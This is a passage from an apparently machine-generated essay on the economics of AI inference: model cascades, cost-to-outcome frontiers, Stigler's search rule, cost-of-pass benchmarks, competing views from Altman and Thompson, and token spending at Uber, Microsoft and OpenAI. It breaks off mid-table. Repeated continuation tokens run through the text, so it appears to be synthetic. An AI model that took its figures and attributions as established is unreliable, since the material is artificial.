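The left side is what the firm spends on trying the small model first, including the second check after each failure. The right side is what it saves on calls to the frontier model.

Nadella's decision engines can avoid the second check by predicting which tasks are hard before any model attempts them. A perfect router would send the 80 easy tasks to the small model and the 20 hard ones to the frontier model, for $0.16 + v per task. That is 44 cents cheaper than using the frontier model for every task, whatever a check costs. Nearly all of the benefit depends on the prediction, because a router that picked 20 tasks at random for the frontier model would cost the same but succeed only 83% of the time.

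Many cascades replace the outside check with the small model's own estimate of whether it is right. Zellinger and Thomson tested this on difficult mathematics questions. For most of the cascades they tried, going straight to the large model was better once a mistake cost more than about ten cents. But a cascade that began with Llama 3.1 405B did better than the large model alone even when a mistake cost $10,000. Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on these questions by itself, worse than a smaller Llama, but it was unusually good at recognizing its own errors. A firm that compared only success rates and token prices would therefore have picked the wrong small model.

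### Which options are on the frontier

The frontier consists of the options that no other option dominates. Zellinger and Thomson define one option as dominating another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

Two more invented options bring the total to five. A medium model costs $0.45 per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time. An employee costs $12, succeeds 99% of the time and needs no separate check.

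| Option | Success rate | Cost per task, $1 check | Cost per task, $5 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 80% | $1.05 | $5.05 |
| Medium model | 90% | $1.45 | $5.45 |
| Cascade | 97% | $1.37 | $6.17 |
| Frontier model | 97% | $1.60 | $5.60 |
| Employee | 99% | $12.00 | $12.00 |

A graph can show each option's cost on the horizontal axis and its success rate on the vertical axis. At $1 per check, the small model is at the lower left, and the cascade is slightly to its right and much higher. The cascade dominates the frontier model, which costs more for the same success rate, and the medium model, which costs more and succeeds less often. The employee is far to the right and a little higher than everything else. That leaves the small model, the cascade and the employee on the frontier.

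At $5 per check, the cascade costs more than the frontier model without succeeding more often. The medium model joins the cost-to-outcome frontier because no cheaper option does as well. Even so, a firm could beat the medium model by sending a random 59% of tasks to the frontier model and the rest to the small one, for 90% success at $5.37. Two firms with access to the same models can have different cost-to-outcome frontiers if checking costs them different amounts.

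A firm can choose among the options on its frontier by comparing the cost of each extra success. If each check costs $1, moving from the small model to the cascade adds 32 cents per task and 17 successes per 100 tasks, so each extra success costs $1.88. Moving from the cascade to the employee costs over $530 for each extra success. A firm might pay that for a payroll run but wouldn't for a product description.

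Li and colleagues, who include several Microsoft researchers, drew a frontier for 18 real models, using success rate and spending per successful attempt. Three models were on it: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol (61.9% success, 12.7 cents), its GPT-5.4 (65.4%, 13.1 cents) and Claude Opus 5 (66.5%, 47.5 cents). These costs exclude checking. If checking adds $1 to every attempt, GPT-5.4 costs $1.66 per success and GPT-5.6-sol $1.74, so GPT-5.6-sol drops off the frontier. Opus 5 would become the cheapest of the three only if a check cost more than about $13, and its small lead in success rate over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance.

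### Stigler's rule for search

Nadella borrowed a rule about shopping from Stigler (1961), who asked in *The Economics of Information* how many sellers a buyer should approach when prices differ. In one of his examples, Chicago dealers quoted between $2,350 and $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. Each extra quote takes time but may turn up a lower price, so the buyer should keep looking until the expected saving from one more quote equals the cost of getting it. Lippman (2016), in *Search and the development of the economics of information*, credits Stigler with the first explicit model of how people acquire information.

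Suppose prices are spread evenly between $100 and $200, and each quote costs $2 to get. The lowest of n quotes will average

$100 + $100/(n + 1)

One quote averages $150 and the lower of two averages $133.33, so the second quote saves $16.67. The sixth saves $2.38, which is more than the $2 it costs, but the seventh would save only $1.79. The buyer should therefore get six quotes, for an expected total of about $126, including $12 of search costs.

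The number of quotes worth getting depends on the stakes and the spread of prices. A buyer who wants ten of the item should get 21 quotes, because any reduction in price applies to all ten. If prices ranged only from $100 to $110, even a second quote would not be worth $2. Nadella applies the same rule when he advises firms to "spend intelligence where outcomes vary and stakes are high".

The returns to extra effort often diminish with AI, as they do in search. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), a second round of automatic review raised the success rate from 62.7% to 65.6% and the cost per attempt from 47 to 61 cents, or about $5 for each extra success. Two more rounds added half a percentage point and 16 cents per attempt, or about $32 for each extra success.

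Stigler's buyer decides on the number of quotes in advance. A buyer who looks at each price as it comes can do better by stopping at the first one of $120 or less. This takes five quotes on average and brings the expected total down to $120. In a cascade, the firm likewise stops at the small model's answer if it is good enough.

But the buyer can see the price, while the firm may not be able to tell whether an answer is right. In the invented example, the small model's answer costs 5 cents and checking it costs $1 or $5. If the firm can't check answers at all, it has no way to choose among the extra ones it gets from more attempts.

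More effort can also make the result worse. A buyer with six quotes can always go back to the cheapest, but in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, a second round of review lowered one model's success rate (Kimi-K2.7-Code) from 60.7% to 58.3%. Stigler showed that returns to search diminish however prices are distributed, but returns to intelligence don't necessarily diminish. A small model may fail ten times on a hard problem that a frontier model solves on its first attempt.

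### Cost-of-Pass and its successors

*Cost-of-Pass* (Erol, El and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure with the same form as (c + v)/p but without the checking cost. A model's cost-of-pass on a problem is the expected cost of one attempt divided by the chance that it gives a correct answer. This is infinite if the model never solves the problem, so Erol and colleagues add a human expert, assumed to be always right, and take the cheapest option for each problem. The average of these lowest costs over a benchmark is the "frontier cost-of-pass".

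They ran ten models, released between May 2024 and January 2025, eight times on each of up to 128 problems from six benchmarks. They priced the expert from typical pay and working times. Some of the results, in dollars per problem with the expert available as a fallback, were:

| Benchmark | Expert alone | Llama-3.1-8B (small) | GPT-4o (large) | o3-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.0023 | 0.0011 |
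| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 58 | 18.58 | 14.07 | 8.18 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 20 | 15.33 | 14.01 | 2.03 |

Small models were cheapest for arithmetic, while reasoning models were cheapest for hard mathematics despite their higher token prices. Erol and colleagues describe large models as the economical choice for knowledge-based questions. GPT-4o came first on a test of social bias, but two reasoning models had the lowest costs on the science questions.

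The cost of the human fallback makes up most of the larger figures. One attempt by o3-mini at a competition problem cost about 2 cents, so nearly all of its $2.03 is the expert's pay for the roughly one problem in ten that it never solved. As with the $10 employee in the invented example, a failure adds more to the total when the fallback costs more. When Erol and colleagues used Indian wages instead of American ones, the cheaper models looked somewhat better.

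They also tracked the frontier cost, which is the cost of using the best available option, over time. From May 2024 to February 2025, it halved about every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition-level problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. These rates come from a curve fitted to a few model releases over those nine months, and they apply only to the part of the cost above the floor that the curve approaches. Asking a model three or four times and taking the majority answer never lowered the frontier cost, because any gain in accuracy was too small to offset the cost of the extra attempts.

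If v, the cost of checking an answer, is left out, random guessing can look cheaper than answering properly, as Erol and colleagues point out. When they told Llama-3.1-8B to answer the four-option science questions at random, it was right about a quarter of the time at almost no cost. Its cost-of-pass was $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best model answering normally. If each check costs $1, random guessing costs about $4 per correct answer, while OpenAI's o1, at 25 cents an attempt and 74% accuracy, costs $1.69.

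They also suggest a stricter definition of success, and several benchmarks from 2026 use one. *Claw-Eval* (2026) divides the cost of three attempts by the share of tasks that a model solves all three times. Li and colleagues calculated total spending per task that a model passed in all 20 attempts. On that measure, GPT-5.6-sol falls from first place to third, and GPT-6 Astra rises from eighth to second. Astra's average success rate is lower, but it passed 231 tasks in all 20 attempts, while GPT-5.6-sol passed 82.

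What counts as a success matters as much as how reliably agents achieve it. In *Vero* (2026), agents wrote software along with proofs that it worked. The most capable agent cost the least per completed project, at $106 compared with at least $182 for the others. But the two weakest agents cost the least per requirement met, because they met easy requirements and rarely finished a project.

Zhang and colleagues go furthest towards a full account of value. They compare any addition to an agent's harness with a bare version of the same agent:

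net value = V × (gain in success rate) + L × (fall in undetected errors) − (extra cost)

Here V is the value of a success and L is the loss from a wrong result that gets through. In their retail tests, giving the agent a plan for each task mattered most when L was low, and the automatic checker mattered most when L was high. But they count a correct result as a success even when the checker withholds it, so the formula does not penalize the checker for the 16 correct results it withheld, which makes the checker look better than it is.

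## Three competing views of inference cost

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree with Nadella, because the result depends on the numbers they use. Some would use the most capable model for nearly everything. Others expect inference to become so cheap that the choice of model hardly matters. And some think that the cost Nadella describes isn't new, or that he is worrying about the wrong one.

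### Pay for the most capable model

Tokens cost very little compared with the value of the work they can replace. In a late 2025 interview, *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella to imagine a machine that produces "Satya tokens", or work as good as Nadella's own. Models at the time cost cents or dollars per million tokens. A million tokens from a machine that could run Microsoft would be worth far more, and a customer who could buy them near that price would be foolish to economize.

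The same reasoning applies to more ordinary work, such as reviewing a supplier's contract. Suppose a correct review is worth $1,000 to a firm. A frontier model costs $20 per review and is right 90% of the time, while a cheaper model costs $2 and is right 80% of the time. After the model's cost, the firm gains an average of $880 per review with the frontier model and $798 with the cheaper one. The frontier model is the better buy as long as a correct review is worth more than $180, which is the extra $18 divided by the extra 10 percentage points of success. Counting the harm from wrong reviews would lower that threshold, because the cheaper model produces twice as many.

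List prices can also exaggerate the difference in cost between models, because a more capable model needs fewer attempts, and therefore fewer checks, and may reach the answer in fewer steps. In the *Vero* tests, the most capable agent cost the least per completed project. Supervision can cost more than the tokens. An engineer on $100 an hour who spends six minutes correcting an agent costs $10, which would buy 2 million tokens at $5 per million.

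Dwarkesh Patel also questioned whether the software around the model would stay valuable. He imagined models progressing from two-minute tasks to tasks lasting several days, until their makers could charge thousands of dollars for something like a coworker who can use any program. He asked why the scaffolding, which Nadella later called the harness, would matter so much if better models need less of it.

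New frontier models are a problem for Nadella's five-step method if they make a firm's tuned model obsolete. If that happens after six months, the firm has only those six months to recover what the tuning cost. Its evals would keep their value, since the firm would use them to test the new model.

Nadella replied that the model makers might be the ones who lose out. They could do all the hard work and still be "one copy away" from seeing it become a commodity, while a company with good scaffolding and its own data could use whichever model was cheapest. He may well be right about who earns the profit, but his argument doesn't help a customer choose a model for a contract review.

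Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave the argument a more general form in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations*. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. If the logarithm is to base 10, each further unit of intelligence takes ten times the resources. He also claimed that the value of a steady rise in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. If so, the value eventually exceeds the cost, and it is worth buying more intelligence even though each unit costs more than the last.

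Altman was writing about value to society, but the value of a single task is usually limited. Handling a $10 refund perfectly can't be worth much more than $10 plus the customer's goodwill, however intelligent the model is. So Altman's argument is strongest for open-ended work such as drug discovery, where a better answer can always be worth more, and weakest for tasks that a model either completes or doesn't. Nadella draws this distinction when he calls many office tasks saturated.

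Dwarkesh Patel brought up Satya tokens because he wanted to know who would get the margin. If one company's model can do work worth $1,000 and no rival's model can, the company can charge nearly $1,000 for it. Customers therefore gain from paying for the best model only while competition keeps its price well below the value of its work.

People who hold this view can accept the first three steps of Nadella's argument, including that inference costs money and that customers should compare this cost with outcomes. They disagree about where the fourth step leads, because they think the outcome matters so much more than the cost that the best trade-off is nearly always at the expensive end of the frontier. Nadella also tells firms to start with the most capable model and keep it for difficult cases, so in practice the two sides disagree about how many cases are difficult.

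### Inference will become too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that electricity would one day be too cheap to meter. Altman applied the phrase to AI in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that intelligence too cheap to meter was "well within grasp".

In *Three Observations*, Sam Altman said that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every 12 months. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he argued that the cost of intelligence should keep falling and approach the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centers.

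Electricity would set a very low floor on the cost of inference. Altman put the average ChatGPT query at about 0.34 watt-hours. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar would pay for roughly 30,000 queries. An agent session that used 1,200 times as much energy would need about 4 cents of electricity. Nearly everything a customer pays above that goes to chips, buildings, staff and profit, which automation and competition would have to remove.

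Ben Thompson made a milder prediction about computer code. In Stratechery's *Microsoft and Software Survival*, from early 2026, he wrote that the cost of code was trending towards zero. But someone still had to manage the work, he wrote, and tokens for the leading models still had "significant marginal costs". He also expected businesses to cut software spending to afford more tokens. The two predictions are compatible because each piece of code can get much cheaper while the total bill for tokens grows.

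A reasonable test of "too cheap to meter" is whether a heavy user of AI costs as little to serve as a heavy user of ordinary hosted software. In the earlier examples, the first costs $500 a year and the second $2, so if usage stays the same, the price of a call has to fall by a factor of 250. At Altman's rate, that takes a little under two and a half years. But Altman also expects lower prices to lead to much more use. If the number of calls per user triples each year, the cost of serving that user falls by only 70% a year, and reaching $2 takes more than four and a half years. If the number of calls grows tenfold each year, the cost doesn't fall at all.

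The cost of a task will disappear along with the price of a token only if customers keep buying the same level of capability and tokens per task grow more slowly than the price falls. Altman's tenfold fall is for "a given level of AI", so a firm that moves to the newest model every year may never see it. Tokens per task may also grow too quickly when agents take on longer jobs.

The cost of checking has to fall too. Suppose each attempt at a task uses $5 of tokens, a person's check costs $2, and the model succeeds 90% of the time. A verified success then costs $7.78 on average, and would still cost $2.22 if the tokens were free. Cheaper tokens alone can therefore cut the total by at most about 71%, and any further reduction would require cheaper checks or fewer attempts.

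Finally, providers need enough chips that competition forces them to pass their savings on. Open-weight models help, because anyone with the hardware can offer them without paying their maker a markup. But somebody still has to provide the computing, as Thompson pointed out in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*. He thought there could eventually be enough of it, once AI is good enough for enough uses, but wrote in spring 2026 that this future "feels further away than ever".

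Thompson's condition poses a problem for Nadella, who says that models are already good enough for much everyday office work. If those tasks don't need better models, and chips and software keep improving, the marginal cost of doing them should fall until it no longer matters. Yet these are the tasks on which Nadella tells firms to save. He could reply that firms will find new and larger tasks, as he argues in the December essay, but then knowing that models are good enough for the old tasks would be little help in predicting what firms will spend.

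Altman's argument accepts the first step of Nadella's but denies that the second will stay true. If the second stops being true, the third no longer holds, because customers have no reason to weigh a cost they barely notice. The work described in the fourth becomes temporary, like writing programs to fit on a floppy disk. Strauss's prediction is a reason not to be too confident in this argument. Nuclear fuel did turn out to be a small part of the cost of nuclear power, but the plants were expensive, and utilities still meter household electricity.

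### Marginal cost is old, or the wrong cost

Venture capitalists noticed the cost of running models well before ChatGPT. Casado and Bornstein (2020), in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, reported that the AI companies they saw often had gross margins of 50–60%, compared with 60–80% or more for comparable software companies and 30–50% for service businesses. The AI companies often spent 25% or more of their revenue on cloud computing. Many spent up to another 10–15% on cleaning and labeling data, and some also employed people to handle cases the model couldn't.

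Casado and Bornstein worked at Andreessen Horowitz, which invested in AI companies, and they based their figures for AI margins on interviews with several founders, so the figures are informative but rough. Their explanation has held up better. An AI product processes a stream of inputs, and "every input needs to be handled, one way or the other". A model handles some and a person handles the rest, so a company that cuts its spending on one tends to spend more on the other. They expected both costs to fall, but never to the near-zero level of ordinary software. They also warned that in many fields each small gain in accuracy takes exponentially more processing. Altman later described much the same curve more optimistically.

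Some of these costs have since changed. Casado and Bornstein found that companies that trained a separate model for each customer had much higher costs than those that shared one model among all customers. A company that calls a general-purpose model avoids that expense, though following Nadella's advice to tune a model for each firm brings part of it back. Casado and Bornstein wrote in a follow-up, *Taming the Tail* (2020), that many of the difficulties seemed "endemic to the problem space".

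Determined AI's *What Andreessen Horowitz Got Wrong About AI* replied that high infrastructure costs were "only reflective of immature technology" and called Andreessen Horowitz's argument myopic for investors who plan five to seven years ahead. Determined AI made software for training models, so it had an interest in telling customers that the costs would come down. Five to seven years from February 2020 is 2025 to 2027, so current software margins are a fair test of who was right.

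Software had marginal costs before AI. Every web search takes some computing, and search engines could offer searches for free because advertising brought in more than they cost. Nadella made a similar point in the 2025 interview. Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, told him that AI cost so much to deliver that it "completely breaks" the business models of subscription software, an argument Nadella himself would make a year later. At the time, Nadella answered with the history of Office. When Microsoft moved Office from its customers' servers to its own, it took on costs that the customers used to pay, and people inside the company feared that it would become permanently less profitable. Instead the market grew enormously, partly because small customers in countries such as India could now rent a fraction of a server.

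The Office precedent is only partly encouraging, because a larger market can make up for a lower margin only if each new customer brings in more than they cost. Office's cloud customers generally met that condition. Heavy users of agents on a flat fee may cost more to serve than they pay, in which case adding more of them increases the loss.

Thompson's objection is more fundamental. In January 2025 Doug O'Laughlin, who writes the newsletter Fabricated Knowledge, wrote that reasoning models had broken one of the internet's core assumptions and that "marginal costs now exist again". Nadella made essentially the same argument 21 months later, as the second step in his October 2026 letter. Thompson replied to O'Laughlin in Stratechery that the relevant cost is opportunity cost, not marginal cost. Chips and buildings are fixed costs, and electricity is cheap compared with the chips. Companies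 run their chips whenever they can, so nobody who has them "is making marginal cost calculations" about whether to use them. But companies do have to decide what to use them for, because computing that goes to one customer can't go to another. The opportunity cost is the money the other customer would have paid.

A hypothetical data center can complete 1 million agent tasks a day. Its chips, building and financing cost $1 million a day whether it is busy or idle, and each task uses 10 cents of electricity. Customers pay $2 per task.

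| | Half-empty | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Average cost per task | $2.10 | $1.10 |
| Extra electricity for one more task | $0.10 | none |
| Revenue lost by turning another task away | none | $2.00 |
| Cost of one more task | $0.10 | $2.00 |

When the data center is full, one more task displaces another that would have used the same electricity, so the owner loses only the $2. One more task therefore costs twenty times as much as when the data center is half-empty, although the chips and the electricity price are the same. Average cost falls as the data center fills, so an owner who looked only at the average would think tasks were cheapest to serve when adding one costs the most.

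The half-empty data center loses $50,000 a day, but its owner should still accept a task at 50 cents, because that adds 40 cents towards the fixed costs. Thompson makes the same point with a widget factory that keeps running at a loss as long as each widget sells for more than its materials cost, although its owner won't build another factory at such prices.

Free users also cost the owner more when the data center is full. Letting them run 200,000 tasks a day costs $20,000 in the half-empty data center and $400,000 in the full one. Thompson therefore argues that ChatGPT's huge consumer audience is a burden for OpenAI as well as an advantage, since business customers would pay for the same computing. He also suggests that the shortage gave Anthropic a reason, besides safety, to limit access to its Mythos model in spring 2026, because offering it to flat-fee subscribers would have used up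 scarce computing. Meta could rent its chips to other companies, so Thompson overstates the case when he says that it faces no such cost in serving consumers because it has no cloud business.

The two columns describe the short run, when the owner can't change the number of chips. If the shortage lasts, the owner can build a second data center, where a task costs $1.10 as long as the data center stays full. Competition should then pull the price down from $2 towards $1.10. If everyone builds too much, the price could fall towards 10 cents, much as the price of telephone directories on CD-ROM fell, and owners would not recover what they paid for their chips. Customers would get something like Altman's cheap intelligence, at the expense of whoever financed the data centers. This would last only until the chips wore out or became obsolete, because nobody would replace them at that price.

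Thompson's argument applies to companies that own chips or lease them for long periods. For a software start-up that buys tokens from Anthropic, inference is a marginal cost, because the start-up pays for every token whether or not Anthropic's data centers are full. This explains why Thompson wrote of "significant marginal costs" in one article and dismissed marginal cost in another a couple of months later. The first article was about software companies that buy tokens, and the second was mostly about companies that own the chips. The two costs are connected, because a shortage of chips raises the price the start-up pays.

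Microsoft both owns data centers and has some products that run on other companies' models. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, from June 2026, Nadella said that Microsoft was short of supply and was turning away some start-ups that wanted to rent its chips, which is an example of opportunity cost.

Casado and Bornstein would agree with Nadella's second step but deny that it is new. Thompson rejects that step for companies with their own chips, but he can accept most of the conclusions Nadella draws from it. The customer of the hypothetical data center pays $2 in any case, and so still has a reason to compare tokens with outcomes. The fourth step gets stronger during a shortage. If Microsoft finds a way to do two tasks with the computing that one used to need, the saving is worth $2 to it when its data centers are full and 10 cents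 when they aren't. Its incentive to advance the cost-to-outcome frontier therefore depends on how scarce chips are, which Nadella's argument leaves out.

### Four questions of fact

Much of this disagreement is about facts that somebody can look up or measure.

1. Are outcomes getting cheaper, or only tokens? Altman's prediction needs the cost of a finished task to fall, including retries and checks, even as people give models harder work.
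2. Do cheaper systems deliver the same outcomes? If they do on most business tasks, Nadella is right to send those tasks to smaller models. If they fail in ways that a firm notices only later, the case for paying for the most capable model is stronger.
3. What has inference done to software margins? Casado and Bornstein would expect lasting damage, and Determined AI expected a recovery. Thompson would look at what companies do with their chips as well as at what each request costs them.
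4. Can firms measure outcomes and put a price on them? Nadella's third step requires it. So does the claim that the value of a better result dwarfs the bill, since a firm can't know this without some idea of what the result is worth.

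## Whether outcomes are getting cheaper

A customer's bill for AI depends on three numbers:

bill = price per token × tokens per task × number of tasks

The price of a token from a model of a given ability can fall while the total bill for AI rises. People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper usually have different ones of these two measures in mind. Suppose a firm uses a model to draft replies to customer complaints, and a year later the price of an equally good model has fallen tenfold. The firm can keep drafting replies, or it can have agents investigate and settle each complaint. The agents could run on a model as good as the old one, or on the newest model at the old price per token.

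| | Year 1, drafts | Year 2, drafts | Year 2, agents, same ability | Year 2, agents, newest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $10 | $1 | $1 | $10 |
| Tokens per complaint | 2,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Model cost per complaint | 2 cents | 0.2 cents | 10 cents | $1 |
| Complaints handled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Bill | $200 | $20 | $3,000 | $30,000 |

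With the newest model, the firm's bill rises 150-fold in the same year that the price of the old model's ability falls tenfold. But settling a complaint may still have become cheaper. If an employee used to spend $5 of working time per complaint after reading the model's draft, and now spends $1 checking the agent's work, the total cost per complaint has fallen from $5.02 to $2.00. The firm can't tell this from the token price or its total bill.

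### The price of a given level of ability

In 2025 the research group Epoch AI studied how the price of reaching a given score had changed over the previous three years on six benchmarks, which covered knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and users' preferences between chatbots. For each score, it tracked the cheapest models that did at least as well and fitted a trend to their prices. The fitted prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. For matching GPT-4 on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science questions that Erol and colleagues also used, the price fell by a factor of 40 a year.

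| Model | Released | Price per million tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | $37.50 | 33% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | $15.00 | 50% |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | $6.00 | 36% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | March 2024 | $0.50 | 33% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | May 2024 | $0.13 | 39% |
| Phi 4 | December 2024 | $0.12 | 53% |

GPT-4's score is a low bar, since guessing gets 25%, but prices fell quickly for higher scores too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 56% in June 2024 at $6 per million tokens, and less than eight months later Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 62% at 18 cents. However, some of the trends are based on only four models released within seven months. Epoch AI also noted that the fastest falls were the most recent, so it was unclear whether they would last.

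*The Price of Progress* (2025) used Epoch AI's benchmark data and found that the price of a given score fell more slowly, by a factor of five to ten a year. The two mathematics trends that Erol and colleagues measured equal yearly factors of 24.5 and 3.23. Because the rates differ so much between two tests of the same subject, a firm can't assume that its own task follows the average.

These figures describe a customer who waits for a cheaper model to reach a fixed standard. Many customers instead buy from the same tier each year and get a better model each time. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected token prices from 2020 to 2026 and found that they fell about 600-fold overall, or a little under threefold a year. Prices fell more slowly within each tier, halving every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, or by 47% and 36% a year. The five- to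 tenfold annual fall for a fixed standard is equivalent to 80–90%. The studies use different data, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a customer who keeps upgrading gets much of the progress as better models and only part of it as lower prices.

A list price also depends on the kind of token. *AI inference pricing is more volatile than most people realize*, a spring 2026 post by the makers of a price index, covers 1,752 products from 44 vendors. Output tokens cost 3.74 times as much as input tokens on average. Reusing stored context saved 66% on products that discounted it, but only about one in five did. Two customers of the same model can therefore pay different average prices per token, depending on how much their agents read, write and reread.

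### Tokens per task

Epoch AI's trends cover the price per token, but models differ in how many tokens they need to reach the same result. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), which summarizes later work by Epoch AI, compares two OpenAI models on a set of university-level mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini at its highest reasoning setting used 43 million output tokens and got about 27% of the problems right. In December, GPT-5.2 at its low setting got the same score with 5 million tokens, or 88% fewer. The saving in money also depends on the price per token. If GPT-5.2's tokens cost three times as much, the cost of reaching that score would have fallen by 65%.

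Tokens per task can fall steeply when the task stays the same. But customers change their tasks, and Bai and colleagues found that moving from a chat to an agent can multiply token use more than a thousandfold.

Developers also have a reason to let models use more tokens. In a 2026 reply to the philosopher Toby Ord, Epoch AI agreed that letting a model compute for longer, on tasks it can solve that way, is often a more efficient way to improve results than further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ord worried that customers would then pay more for every use. Epoch AI answered that this might not last, because the dollar cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

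OpenAI has published figures on how its own staff use AI as they move from chatbots to Codex, its coding agent. Between November 2025 and June 2026, the median active user's output tokens grew 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department. *The Price of Progress* estimates that the price of a given ability falls by up to a factor of ten a year. Even at that rate, the price would have fallen only about 3.8-fold in those seven months, so the median legal user's tokens would still have cost more than three times as much at the end as at the start. Usage probably grew less at other firms, because OpenAI's employees work at an AI company and don't pay for their tokens.

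### Companies that ran out of money for tokens

Bratton's *Uber CTO Shows How Claude Code Can Blow Up AI Budgets* (The Information, April 2026) reported that Uber had used up its AI budget for the year within a few months. Uber's technology chief, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said he was "back to the drawing board". Most of the growth came from coding tools, particularly Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Fortune (2026) later described the budget more narrowly, as one for AI coding tools.

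Uber encouraged demand for AI tools by ranking teams on an internal leaderboard by how much they used them. According to Orosa's *Uber's 2026 AI Budget Ran Out After Claude Code Took Over*, Claude Code spread through roughly 5,000 engineers faster than the company had forecast. Other companies had leaderboards too, and people called the result "tokenmaxxing", which IT之家's *一天烧7000美元！OpenAI研究员疯狂用AI写代码* (2026) explains as using as much AI as possible with little regard for what it produces. By the summer, more and more companies had decided that the productivity gains might not justify the cost. Because some employees were trying to use a lot of tokens, bills from the first half of 2026 are a poor guide to how many a task needs.

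To save money, Uber then limited each employee to $1,500 of tokens a month for each coding tool, according to its June statement to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). In August Naga told Fortune that Uber had brought down its cost per token. That helps with the bill, but it doesn't show that rising use of Claude Code leads to more useful features for customers. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, couldn't make that connection in May, when he said "that link is not there yet".

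According to The Decoder's summary of a report in The Verge, Microsoft decided to cancel most of the Claude Code licenses in the division responsible for Windows and Microsoft 365 and move its developers to GitHub's Copilot CLI. Microsoft's official reason was to settle on one tool, but The Verge's sources said saving money before the end of the financial year was a major motive. Fortune reported that Microsoft had opened up Claude Code to thousands of employees only six months earlier, and that they had taken to it quickly.

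Microsoft replaced a competitor's agent with its own, which keeps the money inside the company and gives its product thousands of demanding users, so the switch doesn't show that coding agents cost more than they are worth. If cost was the motive, the switch is a small example of the fourth step in Nadella's argument, except that the developers had preferred Claude Code. Copilot CLI lacked some of Claude Code's features, so Microsoft may have accepted a somewhat worse outcome for a lower cost.

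### $2,400 a day

Spending has grown faster at OpenAI than at any of these companies. Two OpenAI reports give the value of the tokens its median researcher uses in a day, with gaps filled from a news account and a chart reading.

| | Median per researcher per day |
|---|---|
| Late March 2026 | $14 |
| July | $162 |
| Mid-August | over $600 |
| November report | $2,400 |

The investor Tunguz gives the March figure, and IT之家 gives the July figure. The August figure comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, and the last figure comes from a second report with the same title, which OpenAI published on 18 November. Emberson fitted a trend to the spending in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the rise from $600 to $2,400 equals two more doublings.

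These are all list prices, which OpenAI doesn't pay. By Thompson's reasoning about opportunity cost, the tokens cost the company about $2,400 a day only if it could have sold the same computing to customers at list price.

Results also improved, but by less than spending rose. OpenAI estimated in November that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The median researcher's spending rose about 170-fold over roughly the same period. Comparing these increases doesn't give the change in cost per outcome, because researchers also gave the agents many more tasks, and longer ones. To calculate a cost per outcome, OpenAI would have to publish the number of tasks its agents finished and what the failed ones cost.

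### Whether AI costs more than employees

AI clearly cost Uber less than its employees did, although news headlines in 2026 presented these cases as showing that AI costs more than employees. Orosa reports that heavy users used $2,000 of tokens a month. If all 5,000 engineers had spent that much for a full year, the total would have been $120 million, or about 3.5% of the $3.4 billion that Uber spent on research and development in 2025. Uber used up its AI budget, but that budget must have been a small fraction of what it pays its engineers.

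OpenAI's figures support the headline better. At $2,400 a day, 250 working days cost $600,000, which is more than most software engineers earn, though OpenAI's researchers are not typical engineers. But this compares the list price of one person's tokens with that person's pay, even though the tokens pay for work beyond what the person does. In mid-August, OpenAI's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for each day of human work.

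A comparison by the hour is fairer, and the September report allows a rough one. The median researcher used over $600 a day, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000. The average must have been at least $940, because the top tenth contribute at least $700 to it and the next four tenths at least $240. Divided by 3.1 days of agent time, that is at least $300 per agent-day, or $38 an hour. The true average could be much higher. An hour of an agent's time also isn't worth the same as an hour of a researcher's, because the agent does more than a person could on some work and nothing useful on other work.

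Employers need to know the full cost of the same result with and without AI, including the time people spend on it. Few experiments measure this. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) comes fairly close, although it compares two AI models and has no group working without AI. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had them make a training script run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours of their own working time to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

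If a participant's time costs $100 an hour, the 3.6 hours saved are worth $360. The result is cheaper with Fable 5 unless using the model adds more than $360 in token costs. This was a pilot on a single task, but it shows how a firm could spend more on a newer model and still pay less for the outcome.

### Why revenue per token can rise

On its earnings call of 28 October 2026, Microsoft said that higher revenue per token had helped its results. Average revenue per token can rise even while every model's price falls, if customers buy a larger share of their tokens from the more expensive models.

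| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, price per million | $1.00 | $0.50 |
| Cheap model, tokens | 90 trillion | 50 trillion |
| Expensive model, price per million | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Expensive model, tokens | 10 trillion | 50 trillion |
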